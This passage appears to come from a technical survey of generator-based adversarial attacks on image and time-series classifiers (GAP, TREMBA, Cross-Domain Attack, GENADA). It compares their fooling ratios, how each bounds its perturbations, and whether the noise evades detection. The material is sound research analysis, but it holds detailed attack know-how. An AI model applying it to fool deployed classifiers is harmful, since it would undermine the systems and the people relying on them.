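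Poursaeed and colleagues used the same limits on perturbation size, 2,000 in L2 and 10 in L-infinity. Each is about 4% of the average norm of an ImageNet photograph. Both groups measured the fooling ratio on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. The figures are historical, since they come from attacks of 2016 to 2018 on classifiers with no defences. The numbers in VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 are layer counts. ResNet-152 also has shortcuts that let signals skip some layers. GoogLeNet is the first version of Google's Inception design, and Inception-v3 is a later one.

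| Budget | Classifier | GAP | Iterative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 = 2,000 | VGG-16 | 93.9% | 90.3% |
| L2 = 2,000 | VGG-19 | 94.9% | 84.5% |
| L2 = 2,000 | ResNet-152 | 79.5% | 88.5% |
| L-infinity = 10 | VGG-16 | 83.7% | 78.3% |
| L-infinity = 10 | VGG-19 | 80.1% | 77.8% |
| L-infinity = 10 | Inception | 82.7% (v3) | 78.9% (v1) |

(Poursaeed and colleagues print 78.8% for the iterative method on VGG-16 at L-infinity 10. The table uses the 78.3% that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported.)

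Five of the six rows compare the two methods on the same classifier. GAP did better in four of them, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and worse on ResNet-152, by 9 points. Poursaeed and colleagues give no L-infinity result for ResNet-152, where the iterative method reached 84.0%, so it is unclear whether GAP was weaker against that network in general or only under the L2 budget.

The Inception row is unfair because it compares GAP's result on Inception-v3 with Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' result on Inception-v1, as they had not tested v3. GAP's figure also depends on the loss. The preprint reports 79.2%, a lead of 0.3 points. In the conference version, Poursaeed and colleagues report 82.7% after replacing the least-likely-class loss, which they used for the two VGG networks, with one computed from the classifier's raw scores. That change gained 3.5 points, more than GAP's lead on VGG-19 at the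 same budget.

The two methods also had different aims. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm stops when it reaches its threshold, so it might have reached higher fooling ratios if it had continued. GAP's training keeps lowering the loss for as long as the attacker runs it.

The two norms produced very different patterns. Under the L2 limit, the universal perturbation for VGG-16 contained a bird-like shape in its top left corner. Poursaeed and colleagues suggest that the generator produced a bird because that fooled the classifier on the most images. An L2 limit allows the noise to be concentrated in one area, just as Baluja and Fischer's L2 penalty allowed the soccer-ball ghost. The L-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately, so leaving some pixels unchanged doesn't allow larger changes elsewhere, and the noise covered the whole image.

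Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had seen a related effect in GoogLeNet, which assigned most images to a few dominant labels under their universal noise, although their algorithm did not target any label. They hypothesised that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images. If so, pushing images towards one of these labels is an efficient way to fool a classifier on many photographs at once, which fits the bird.

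### Noise made for each photograph

For untargeted image-dependent attacks, Poursaeed and colleagues used a ResNet generator with six residual blocks and L-infinity budgets of 7, 10 and 13. The table gives the fooling ratio, with the classifier's remaining accuracy in brackets.

| L-infinity budget | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 66.9% (30.0%) | 68.4% (28.8%) | 85.3% (13.7%) |
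| 10 | 80.8% (17.7%) | 84.1% (14.6%) | 98.3% (1.7%) |
| 13 | 88.5% (10.6%) | 90.7% (8.6%) | 99.5% (0.5%) |

Inception-v3 was by far the easiest of the three networks to fool. Under attack at a budget of 10, it classified 1.7% of images correctly, compared with 17.7% for VGG-16. Poursaeed and colleagues describe the noise as simple patterns that change the prediction for most images and also contain features of the particular photograph.

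On VGG-16 at a budget of 10, the image-dependent generator fooled the classifier on 80.8% of images, compared with 83.7% for the universal perturbation. This is odd because an image-dependent generator could output the universal pattern for every image, so the best possible one must do at least as well as the best universal generator. With 50,000 images, the sampling error is only about 0.2 points, so the choice of test photographs does not explain the 2.9-point gap.

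The shortfall must come from training. The loss may be one cause, since the universal figure came from the least-likely-class loss, whereas in the preprint Poursaeed and colleagues name the correct-label loss for image-dependent attacks. A network that has to produce suitable noise for every photograph is also harder to train than one that has to produce a single pattern. The 80.8% figure is the success rate of one trained generator, and a better one with the same noise limit could have fooled VGG-16 more often. The other results in the table also depend on how well each generator was trained, so the VGG networks may be less robust relative to Inception-v3 than they appear.

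### Aiming at a chosen class

Poursaeed and colleagues claim to have made the first effective targeted universal perturbations on ImageNet. They call this the hardest of the four attacks, because one fixed pattern must make the classifier give the same wrong answer for every photograph. They attacked Inception-v3 with a ResNet generator at an L-infinity limit of 10. As with ATNs, each target class needs its own generator.

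The classifier assigned an average of 52.0% of images to the attacker's target class, over ten randomly chosen targets. With image-dependent noise under the same size limit, the average was 89.1%. Poursaeed and colleagues also give results for individual classes, five of which appear for both kinds of noise.

| Target class | Universal | Image-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle | 89.3% | 98.1% |
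| Soccer ball | 74.1% | 91.3% |
| Knot | 63.6% | 95.0% |
| Teapot | 62.2% | 90.6% |
| Hamster | 60.0% | 87.4% |

All five universal results exceed the ten-class average of 52.0%, as does a sixth, 61.8% for finch. If those six were among the ten, the other four classes averaged only about 27%. The illustrated examples therefore make it look easier than it is for an attacker to target an arbitrary class with one pattern. For image-dependent noise, the five classes average 92.5%, which is much closer to the ten-class average for that kind of noise.

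The difference between universal and image-dependent noise was largest for the knot, at 31 points, and smallest for the jigsaw puzzle, at 9. A jigsaw's interlocking lines can cover any photograph, which may be why one fixed pattern worked almost as well as noise fitted to the image, though Poursaeed and colleagues do not offer that explanation. They report that the universal patterns resemble their target class, and that the image-dependent noise shows features of both the target and the photograph. GAP's targeted noise thus seems to work partly by adding faint features of the target class to the image.

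### Noise used on a different classifier

To measure transfer, Poursaeed and colleagues trained a universal perturbation against one classifier, with an L2 budget of 2,000, and added it to images given to another. The table lists the classifiers used in training by row and the classifiers under attack by column.

| Trained against | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 93.9% | 89.6% | 52.2% |
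| VGG-19 | 88.0% | 94.9% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 31.9% | 30.6% | 79.5% |
| VGG-16 and VGG-19 together | 90.5% | 90.1% | 54.1% |

Noise transferred well between the two VGG networks, which have similar architectures, and much less well from them to ResNet-152. It transferred worst from ResNet-152 to the VGG networks.

For the last row, Poursaeed and colleagues trained one generator against both VGG networks at once, using a weighted sum of the two fooling losses. The attacker can set the weights according to how hard each classifier is to fool. They conclude that joint training improves transfer, but the evidence is weak. On ResNet-152, the only classifier left out of training, the fooling ratio was 1.9 points higher than with the better of the two single-network attacks. On the VGG networks themselves, it was 3.4 and 4.8 points lower than with training against each one alone.

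Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reported a similar table for their iterative method. Noise made against VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 on 63.4% of images, and noise made against ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on 47.0%. Both figures are higher than GAP's, but they come from an L-infinity budget of 10, so the comparison does not show that the iterative noise transfers better.

### Street scenes

Poursaeed and colleagues also attacked semantic segmentation, the task of giving every pixel a label such as "road". The target of a targeted attack is then a map with a label for every pixel. The same losses apply, with the classifier's output at each pixel compared to the matching label in the map.

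Poursaeed and colleagues attacked FCN-8s, a segmentation network, using street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, which has 2,975 training and 500 validation images. They reduced the images to 1,024 by 512 pixels and used the same target map for all of them, which they took from an earlier iterative attack so that the results would be comparable. The success rate is the share of pixels that receive the label on the target map, including any that would have matched it without the attack.

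| Targeted attack on FCN-8s | L-infinity = 5 | L-infinity = 10 | L-infinity = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, GAP | 79.5% | 92.1% | 97.2% |
| Universal, earlier iterative attack | 80.3% | 91.0% | 96.3% |
| Image-dependent, GAP | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.2% |

GAP's universal attack nearly matched the iterative one, trailing by 0.8 points at the smallest budget and leading by about 1 point at the other two. This is weak evidence that GAP was the stronger attack, but it supports Poursaeed and colleagues' claim that one design works across tasks, since the iterative attack was designed specifically for segmentation. GAP's universal noise again looked like its target, in this case the label map.

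For untargeted attacks, *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* reports mean intersection over union. This metric divides the area where a class's predicted and true regions overlap by the total area they cover, then averages the result over the classes. A perfect prediction scores 100%, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

| L-infinity budget | Score under universal noise | Score under image-dependent noise |
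|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.8% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 2.1% | 0.4% |

With image-dependent noise, the network usually labelled the scene as road or background. Image-dependent noise was more effective here than universal noise at every size limit, unlike in the VGG-16 result.

### Speed and blur

Speed is the main practical argument for a generator. In the appendix to the preprint, Poursaeed and colleagues report how long it takes to produce noise for one image on two kinds of graphics processor.

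| Task | Generator | Titan Xp | Tesla K40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, Inception-v3 | ResNet, 6 blocks | 0.27 ms | 4.7 ms |
| Targeted, Inception-v3 | ResNet, 6 blocks | 0.28 ms | 4.8 ms |
| Targeted, FCN-8s | U-Net, 8 layers | 132.8 ms | 511.7 ms |
| Targeted, FCN-8s | ResNet, 9 blocks | 335.7 ms | 2,396.9 ms |

*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* compares GAP's 0.28 milliseconds with an optimisation-based attack from 2017 that reportedly took several minutes per image. It takes the slower figure from that attack's paper and does not time both methods on the same machine, but hardware alone could not explain a difference this large. The GAP times also exclude training.

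The sub-millisecond times may be too low to be accurate. The Titan Xp was about 17 times as fast as the Tesla K40 on the classification generators but only four to seven times as fast on the segmentation generators, and Poursaeed and colleagues do not explain why. The segmentation generators were also much slower than the classification generators, because both the generators and the pictures were larger. At 335.7 milliseconds per picture, an attacker could perturb about three pictures a second, which is too slow for ordinary video.

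Poursaeed and colleagues also tested whether the noise still works after a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The blur's width, σ, is measured in pixels. They report the destruction rate, the share of successful attacks that stop working after the blur, for untargeted image-dependent noise at an L-infinity budget of 16.

| Attack | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.25 |
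|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| Iterated FGSM | 0.0% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 23.0% |

At the widest blur, GAP's noise failed about a third as often as iterated FGSM's. The test used a budget of 16, larger than any in GAP's main classification results, so it does not show how well noise at 10 would withstand blurring.

Blur weakened targeted attacks on segmentation more. At a budget of 10, the success rate fell from 96.3% without blur to 80.0% at σ = 1 and 69.6% at σ = 1.25. With the widest blur, it fell from 87.0% to 57.1% at a budget of 5, and from 98.2% to 78.8% at a budget of 20. Making thousands of pixels match a chosen map is a stricter requirement than getting any wrong label for the whole picture, so a small loss of signal lowers the success rate more.

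## Ways to limit a generator's output

GAP limits its noise by multiplying the whole raw output by one number. Other generators clip each value separately or pass it through a function whose output cannot exceed the budget. All three methods enforce a hard bound, but they turn the same raw output into very different noise, and some make a generator harder to train.

### Four operations on one output

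Suppose a generator's raw output $r$ at four pixel values is (40, −4, 2, 0) and the L-infinity budget is 10. The table shows the result of applying four operations to $r$. The last column gives the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values, which would be 40 if every value changed by the full budget.

| Operation | Final value $\delta_i$ | Result | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | $r_i \cdot \min(1,\, \varepsilon / \lVert r \rVert_\infty)$ | (10, −1, 0.5, 0) | 11.5 |
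| Clipping | $\max(-\varepsilon,\, \min(\varepsilon,\, r_i))$ | (10, −4, 2, 0) | 16 |
| ε·tanh | $\varepsilon \tanh(r_i)$ | (10, −9.99, 9.64, 0) | 29.6 |
| ε·sign | $\varepsilon\, \text{sign}(r_i)$ | (10, −10, 10, 0) | 30 |

Scaling keeps the first value ten times the size of the second. Clipping cuts the 40 to 10 and leaves the other values unchanged. The tanh function pushes anything much larger than 1 close to the limit, and sign replaces every positive value with 10 and every negative value with −10.

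If the classifier behaves as linearly as Goodfellow and colleagues suggested, an attacker with an L-infinity budget should change every pixel by the full amount allowed, as FGSM does. Scaling does worst by that standard. But the argument assumes that each raw value has the right sign. If the last value had been 0.001 instead of 0, tanh would have turned it into 0.01 and the sign function would have turned it into 10, so the sign function gives a value near zero as much weight as a large one.

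The example exaggerates the difference between clipping and tanh, because the two methods need raw values on different scales. To change a pixel by 4, a generator trained with clipping has to output 4, whereas one trained with ε·tanh has to output about 0.42. Dividing the raw output by ε before applying tanh puts the two on the same scale and gives (9.99, −3.80, 1.97, 0), which is almost the same as the result of clipping.

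### The nearest permitted perturbation

Projected gradient descent moves an oversized perturbation to the nearest permitted point, normally measured by Euclidean distance (the L2 norm of the difference). Whether scaling or clipping finds that point depends on the norm used to limit the noise.

Under an L2 budget, the permitted perturbations fill a ball, and scaling projects the raw output onto it. The raw output above has an L2 norm of about 40.2. With a budget of 10, scaling gives (9.94, −0.99, 0.50, 0), which is 30.2 away from the raw output. No permitted perturbation is closer, because a vector of norm 40.2 is at least 30.2 away from any vector of norm 10 or less.

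An L-infinity budget limits each value of the perturbation separately, so the permitted perturbations fill a cube. Projecting onto this cube means clipping each value to its range, as Huang and Zhang (2019) note in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*. Clipping moves the example by 30, compared with 30.19 for scaling.

The difference is much larger for a whole image. Suppose that one of the 150,528 values in a colour image has a raw output of 40 and all the others have 8. Clipping changes one value and moves the output by 30. Scaling also shrinks every 8 to 2, which moves the output by about 2,328. (If distance means the largest single difference, the two methods tie at 30, because many points of the cube are then equally near.)

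Clipping can also enforce an L2 budget. Limiting each of the 150,528 values to ±5.15 guarantees an L2 norm of at most 2,000, but it rules out concentrated patterns such as the bird that GAP generated under that budget.

A few generators use other norms. *OMG-ATTACK* (2023) limits the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, by projecting the generator's output onto an L1 ball and scaling it to the budget. Under an L1 limit, a single pixel can use the whole budget. With an L1 budget of 20, scaling the example gives (17.4, −1.7, 0.9, 0), whereas projecting it to the nearest permitted point gives (20, 0, 0, 0), which removes the small changes.

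### What the generator can learn through each bound

When a generator is trained with a hard bound on its output, backpropagation multiplies the gradient at each final value by the slope of the bounding operation, which is how fast the final value changes with its own raw value. If the slope is zero, the generator gets no direct signal about that value.

| Raw value | Scaling | Clipping | ε·tanh | ε·sign |
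|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.013 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 10 | undefined |

Clipping passes the full gradient back to the generator only when a raw value is inside the budget. This is a problem when a value outside the budget has the wrong sign. If the first pixel's raw value is 40, it is clipped to 10, even if the attack would work better with −10. The loss has a gradient toward −10, but a small change to the raw value doesn't change the image, so the gradient stops at the clip.

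Projected gradient descent also clips, but its clipped pixels don't get stuck, because it updates the perturbation directly and continues from the clipped values. With a budget of 10, a pixel clipped to 10 can move to 8 in the next step. If a generator's raw value for a pixel is 40, it stays at 40 until the weights change, and the weights respond only to pixels inside the budget, in this image or others in the batch. Because the same weights produce every pixel, those changes can bring the 40 back into range, but the clipped pixel has no influence on them.

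Scaling keeps the slopes of the smaller values above zero, but one large value reduces all of them. If the 40 were 400, the noise would be (10, −0.1, 0.05, 0) and the slopes of the other three values would be 0.025. The largest value has a slope of zero because its own final value stays at 10, but training can still lower it through its effect on the other values. Lowering it from 40 to 20 would double every other change, so training would push it down if that helped the attack. This seems to work in practice. Poursaeed and colleagues found that their L-infinity universal noise used the full budget at each pixel, which scaling can only produce if the raw values are all about the same size.

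The slope of tanh falls gradually as the raw value moves away from zero, so a value that is slightly too large still has a nonzero gradient. The slope at a raw value of 2 is about 7% of the slope at zero, and at 4 it is about 0.1%. By 40, tanh equals 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and the slope is exactly zero, as it is for values that have been clipped. In exact arithmetic, tanh never reaches the limit. Reaching 99% of it takes a raw value of about 2.65, where the slope is 2% of its maximum, so training slows down as the noise approaches full strength.

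Huang and Zhang chose ε·tanh for an attack called TREMBA because it makes a separate projection unnecessary. Their generator's encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder turns the list into a raw perturbation, which then passes through ε·tanh. To attack an unfamiliar model, TREMBA adjusts the list rather than the pixels, using the scores that the model returns for slightly different lists. Every list produces a perturbation within the budget, whereas an attack that searches directly over pixels has to clip after every step.

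A generator can use the sign function only after training. The function's slope is zero everywhere except at zero, where the output jumps from −10 to 10, so no gradient would reach the weights during training. FGSM avoids this problem because it applies the sign function to a gradient it has already computed and never differentiates through the function.

Wang and colleagues' benchmark roughly compares tanh and sign in attacks that start afresh on each image. They crafted noise against ResNet-50 with an L-infinity budget of 16 and tested it on 13 models, including ResNet-50 itself and five defences. An iterated attack that uses momentum and sign had an average success rate of 38.3%, and one that uses tanh with a different momentum rule had 36.3%. Because the momentum rule also changed, the two-point difference is weak evidence about tanh itself. Another method in the benchmark takes the excess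 that clipping would discard and spreads it over the surrounding pixels. It averaged 44.7%, compared with 27.7% for plain iterated FGSM, but part of the gain may come from its larger steps.

### Clipping a whole image back towards the original

In GAP and TREMBA, the network outputs a perturbation, the attack bounds it, and the result goes on top of the photograph. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, had the generator output a whole image instead, with no limit on how far it strays from the original. They then clipped it:

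$$x' = \text{clip}\Big(\min\big(x+\varepsilon,\; \max(G(x),\, x-\varepsilon)\big)\Big)$$

The formula first raises any pixel that is more than ε below the original, then lowers any pixel that is more than ε above it, and finally clips the result to the valid range. The paper describes the generator's output as "scaled to have a fixed norm", but the formula clips the output rather than scaling it.

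Suppose three pixels of the photograph $x$ are 120, 200 and 45, the budget is 10, and the generator outputs 125, 60 and 240. The attack image $x'$ is then 125, 190 and 55, so the perturbation is (5, −10, 10). Clipping the difference between the generator's output and the photograph, (5, −140, 195), gives the same result. In general, $x'$ equals $x$ plus the clipped value of $G(x) - x$, so this method is equivalent to ordinary clipping of a perturbation. The third pixel would be 55 for any raw value of 55 or more, so beyond that limit only the direction of the change matters.

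To leave a pixel unchanged, a generator that outputs perturbations can output zero, but one that outputs images has to reproduce the pixel, and any error becomes noise. If an image generator output mid-grey everywhere, the attack would move every pixel up to 10 levels towards grey and lower the photograph's contrast. Unlike Baluja and Fischer's redrawing networks, Cross-Domain Attack clips the result to keep every pixel within 10 levels of the original, however inaccurate the generator's image is, so its limit is as strict as GAP's.

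Outputting an image also makes saturation more likely. The gradient passes only at pixels where the raw image is within the budget of the photograph, a band of 21 levels out of 256 when the budget is 10. If the raw values were spread evenly and had no relation to the photograph, the gradient would pass at only about 8% of pixels. Real outputs do depend on the photograph, but they can look very different from it. Setting the budget to 255 when running a trained generator removes the limit. Naseer suggests doing this, in the instructions for the published code, to see the "beautiful images" that the network produces before the clip.

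Saturation did not prevent effective training. Cross-Domain Attack generators trained on ImageNet with a budget of 10, each against the network it attacked, fooled VGG-16 on 99.75% of validation images and VGG-19 on 99.80%. GAP reached 80.8% and 84.1% on the same networks with the same budget. The difference cannot be attributed to the clip, because Cross-Domain Attack also uses a new loss, which compares the classifier's scores on the clean and perturbed images.

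### Smoothing before the clip

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* also tests a variant that smooths the generator's raw image before clipping it, using a Gaussian blur over a 3 by 3 window with a width of 1 pixel. Clipping has to come last because blurring a whole image mixes neighbouring pixels of the photograph, and where these differ sharply the change can exceed any reasonable limit. Blurring only a perturbation that is already within ±10 would keep it within that limit, because each new value is a weighted average of the old ones.

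The blur also adds noise of its own. Suppose a photograph has a bright pixel of 250 in a row of dark pixels of 10, and the generator copies it perfectly. Along the row, the blur uses weights of about 0.27, 0.45 and 0.27, so the bright pixel falls to 118 and its two neighbours rise to 76. Clipping with a budget of 10 brings them back to 240 and 20. The blur alone has produced a perturbation of (10, −10, 10), which uses the full budget at all three pixels. Smoothing a whole image and then clipping it therefore softens the photograph's own edges as far as the budget allows.

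Smoothing strengthened the noise against an adversarially trained model but weakened it against a normally trained one. Naseer, Khan and colleagues trained a generator against Inception-v3 on a collection of paintings and tested it on 1,000 photographs with a budget of 16. Smoothing raised the fooling ratio from 69.3% to 85.2% against an Inception-v3 whose training had included adversarial examples, and lowered it from 98.9% to 93.6% against a normally trained ResNet-152. For generators trained on ImageNet, the ratio rose from 55.4% to 78.6% against the first model and fell from 98.1% to 91.8% against the second. A larger blur window weakened the noise against both kinds of model. Naseer, Khan and colleagues attribute this to the raw image becoming so smooth that little useful pattern is left after clipping.

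The training procedure in the 2019 paper has no smoothing step. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, put the blur into the formula used for training:

$$x' = \text{clip}\Big(\min\big(x+\varepsilon,\; \max(W * G(x),\, x-\varepsilon)\big)\Big)$$

Here $W * G(x)$ is the raw image after a fixed 3 by 3 Gaussian blur. The blur is differentiable, so the gradient passes through it to the generator, which can learn to compensate. Naseer and colleagues say that this steers training away from redundant fine-grained noise. In their component-by-component test, they used noise made against ResNet-50 to attack a VGG-16 trained on stylised images, and adding the blur improved the attack. They report a much larger gain from also training on rotated, cropped and recoloured copies of the photographs. The test used only one victim model, of an unusual kind,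 so it leaves open whether smoothing during training avoids the loss against ordinary models seen in 2019.

The 2021 method clips the attack image made from each altered copy to within ε of that copy, not of the original photograph. The generator is therefore trained on the same task it performs in use, where the only reference is the image it receives.

### Training with tanh and attacking with sign

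*GENADA* trains generators to attack binary classifiers of time series, such as records of electricity use. During training, the perturbation is $\varepsilon\tanh(G(x))$, and the loss is the frozen classifier's ordinary loss with the label reversed. For the attack, *GENADA* replaces tanh with sign because, according to the paper, sign makes the perturbation's L-infinity norm exactly ε, while tanh only keeps it below ε.

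The size of this change depends on the raw output. Where a trained generator outputs 3, tanh already uses 99.5% of the budget, so sign adds almost nothing. Where it outputs 0.1, tanh uses 10% of the budget and sign uses all of it, which makes the perturbation ten times larger than the generator learned to produce. The attack grows stronger if those small outputs had the right sign, but it can grow weaker if they were small because a larger perturbation would have hurt. The published experiments don't test tanh in place of sign in the same generator, so the effect of the switch on the fooling ratio is unknown.

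The GENADA experiments tested the complete method on three datasets and three classifiers: an LSTM (which reads the series step by step), a convolutional ResCNN, and a transformer called PatchTST. The budget was between 0.3 and 0.4 on normalised data. Each entry in the table is the fooling ratio of the best generator tested.

| Dataset | Classifier | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | GENADA | Iterated GENADA |
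|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 36.1% | 11.3% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| PowerCons | PatchTST | 38.2% | 67.4% | 66.1% | 57.2% |
| PowerCons | ResCNN | 38.2% | 88.7% | 45.6% | 74.4% |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 53.3% | 82.0% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| GunPoint | PatchTST | 87.6% | 96.9% | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| GunPoint | ResCNN | 6.4% | 98.9% | 87.3% | 77.3% |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 82.4% | 87.3% | 78.9% | 75.7% |
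| Strawberry | PatchTST | 62.9% | 89.3% | 95.1% | 90.0% |
| Strawberry | ResCNN | 22.7% | 96.9% | 97.3% | 53.0% |

The single-pass generator beat FGSM in six of the nine rows and iterated FGSM in three. One of those three wins, on Strawberry with ResCNN, was by only one or two of the 370 test series. Choosing the best generator for each entry also favours GENADA, because FGSM has no generator to choose. *GENADA* calls the quality comparable to strong baselines, which is generous for PowerCons with ResCNN, where iterated FGSM was 43 points ahead.

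Iterated GENADA runs the generator several times and lets each pass add at most ε divided by the number of passes. It also takes the sign of the generator's output when attacking, but the norm of the total perturbation can be smaller than ε because steps in opposite directions cancel. For example, a value that moves up in 12 of 15 passes and down in 3 ends at 0.6ε. The final clip in the published procedure is redundant, because the steps cannot add up to more than ε.

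A further version keeps tanh for the attack as well. Instead of training against the classifier, the generator learns to copy perturbations that iterated FGSM made in advance. The values in these perturbations often lie strictly between −ε and ε. With ten steps of ε/10, for example, a value whose gradient pointed up seven times and down three times ends at 0.4ε. A generator ending in sign could output only −ε or ε, so it could never match this value. Copying needs no further access to the classifier's gradients, and *GENADA* reports that on Strawberry, the largest dataset, the best copies nearly equalled the original attack.

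This version also has a separate training budget. When it is small, the attack behaves much like sign, even though the function is still tanh. Suppose the generator is trained to copy a perturbation of 0.15, and the attack budget is 0.3. If the training budget is also 0.3, the generator learns a tanh value of 0.5, and the attack reproduces the 0.15. With a training budget of 0.6, it learns 0.25, and the attack's perturbation is only 0.075. With a training budget of 0.15, tanh has to approach 1, and the attack applies nearly the full 0.3.

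### A limit in training or only in the attack

The methods above place the limit at different stages.

| Attack | Limit during training | Limit during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GAP | Scaling | Scaling |
| Cross-Domain Attack | Clipping around the image | Same, with optional smoothing first |
| TREMBA | ε·tanh | ε·tanh |
| GENADA | ε·tanh | ε·sign |
| GENADA, copying iterated FGSM | ε·tanh, adjustable ε | ε·tanh |

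In every row, the generator trains under some kind of hard bound. An attacker could instead train it without one and clip the noise afterwards. The perturbations would satisfy the budget just as strictly, but the generator would have learned to attack with unclipped noise.

Suppose that fooling a classifier takes a total change of 6,000 levels, in any pixel values. A generator trained with no limit on single values may learn to change 100 values by 60 levels each. Clipping each change to 10 levels after training reduces the total to 1,000, and the attack fails. A generator trained with the clip in place gains nothing from larger changes, so it has to learn to change 600 values by 10 levels each, which clipping does not alter.

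A search that can temporarily exceed the limit may get past poor solutions. One per-image attack that Wang and colleagues tested allows this and averaged 32.3%, compared with 27.7% for iterated FGSM. But it also uses gradients from additional classes, so the higher average may not come from exceeding the limit. For a generator, GENADA's change from tanh to sign is a mild mismatch, since both functions keep the perturbation within the same budget.

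Training with a limit also ties the generator to a budget, more firmly with some operations than others. An attacker who trains with ε·tanh can double the noise by doubling ε. With clipping, a larger budget changes only the values that the old limit cut off, so the raw output (40, −4, 2, 0) becomes (20, −4, 2, 0) at a budget of 20. Under GAP's formula, a generator trained at 10 whose largest raw value is 12 can produce at most 12, even if the attacker sets a higher limit. In each case the pattern was optimised for the original budget, so retraining at the new one would probably work better. The Cross-Domain Attack code takes the budget as a setting in both training and testing, and its examples use 10 for both.

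### Valid pixels and whole numbers

Before the image with the added noise is saved to a file, its pixel values must be limited to the range 0 to 255 and, for most image formats, rounded to whole numbers.

With an L-infinity budget, the limits around the original and the valid range of 0 to 255 are both intervals for each pixel, so the attacker can clip to them in either order and get the nearest image that satisfies both. With an L2 budget, clipping to the valid range after scaling can leave part of the budget unused. For example, if two pixels have values of 250 and 100, the raw output is (30, 40) and the L2 budget is 15, scaling gives (9, 12). The first pixel stops at 255, so the final perturbation is (5, 12), with a norm of 13. The second pixel could have changed by 14.1 within the same budget.

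Clipping the perturbed image to the valid pixel range also stops gradients. If the generator's output would brighten a white pixel, no gradient passes back through that pixel, whichever method was used to bound the perturbation. A pixel near 0 or 255 can use its full budget in only one direction. If tanh or sign pushes it in the other direction, clipping removes the part of the change that falls outside the range.

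Rounding cannot push a change over an L-infinity budget that is a whole number of pixel levels, provided the original pixel is also a whole number. A change of at most 10, for example, is still at most 10 after rounding. Budgets stated on the 0 to 1 scale may not convert to a whole number of levels. Huang and Zhang used 0.03125 on ImageNet, which is 7.97 levels, so a full-strength change rounds to 8, a negligible excess. Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet bound of 0.01 is 2.55 levels if it refers to that scale. A full-strength change would then round to 3, which is 18% over the budget, and rounding down to 2 would leave 22% of the budget unused.

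Rounding also affects the four operations differently. Clipping the example output already gives whole numbers, and sign always does when the budget is a whole number. The tanh result (10, −9.99, 9.64, 0) rounds to (10, −10, 10, 0), which is the sign result, so for this output the two are identical in the saved file. Rounding affects scaling the most. Scaling the raw output (400, −4, 2, 0) gives (10, −0.1, 0.05, 0), which rounds to (10, 0, 0, 0), leaving only the outlier.

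Under an L2 budget, rounding can push the noise over the limit. If the rounding errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, they have an L2 norm of about 112 over 150,528 values. If they are also independent of the noise, they raise a noise norm of 2,000 to about 2,003. An attacker who needs the saved file to satisfy the budget exactly can scale the noise to a slightly lower limit before rounding. Rounding during training would not help, because its slope, like that of the sign function, is zero almost everywhere.

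## Whether a size limit makes the noise invisible

Researchers limit the size of adversarial noise mainly so that people will not see it. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Without a limit, the changes to an image can grow large.
2. People notice large changes.
3. An attack that people notice fails.
4. An attacker therefore needs a limit, and a limit is enough to hide the noise.

The last step is that a size limit is both needed and enough to make the noise invisible, but the other three steps support only the need for a limit. People who notice large changes may also notice small ones, so the argument doesn't show that a limit is enough. A limit may not be needed either, because an attacker with a reason to keep changes small might manage it with a soft penalty.

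Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that the usual norm limits are neither necessary nor sufficient for an image to look like the original. By this they mean that some images outside the limits still look like the original, and some images within them do not.

### Noticed by a person or flagged by a program

Poursaeed and colleagues worried that unlimited noise would be detectable, which could mean that a person notices it or that a program flags it. One can happen without the other. In a photograph of clear sky, neighbouring pixel values may differ by only one or two levels. Noise that alternates between +10 and −10 makes them differ by about 20. A program that averages the differences between neighbours would easily detect this, while a person looking at a small picture on a phone might see nothing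 odd. Conversely, any passer-by can see a sticker on a road sign, but a program that looks for unusual grain probably wouldn't flag it.

A norm limit is an even weaker guarantee against detection by a program than by a person, because a program reads exact pixel values and can add up tiny irregularities over the whole image.

### How far changes grow without a hard bound

The faded digits and ghostly soccer balls in Baluja and Fischer's images show that changes can become visible when only a penalty limits their size. How visible they are depends on the strength of the penalty, and two attacks from 2026 differed widely in this respect.

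A convenient measure of size here is the root-mean-square (RMS) change, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values. It gives the typical change per value. Papers often convert it to a logarithmic scale, the peak signal-to-noise ratio or PSNR, measured in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMS change}}$$

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. An RMS change of 10 levels gives 28.1 decibels, and halving the change adds about 6.

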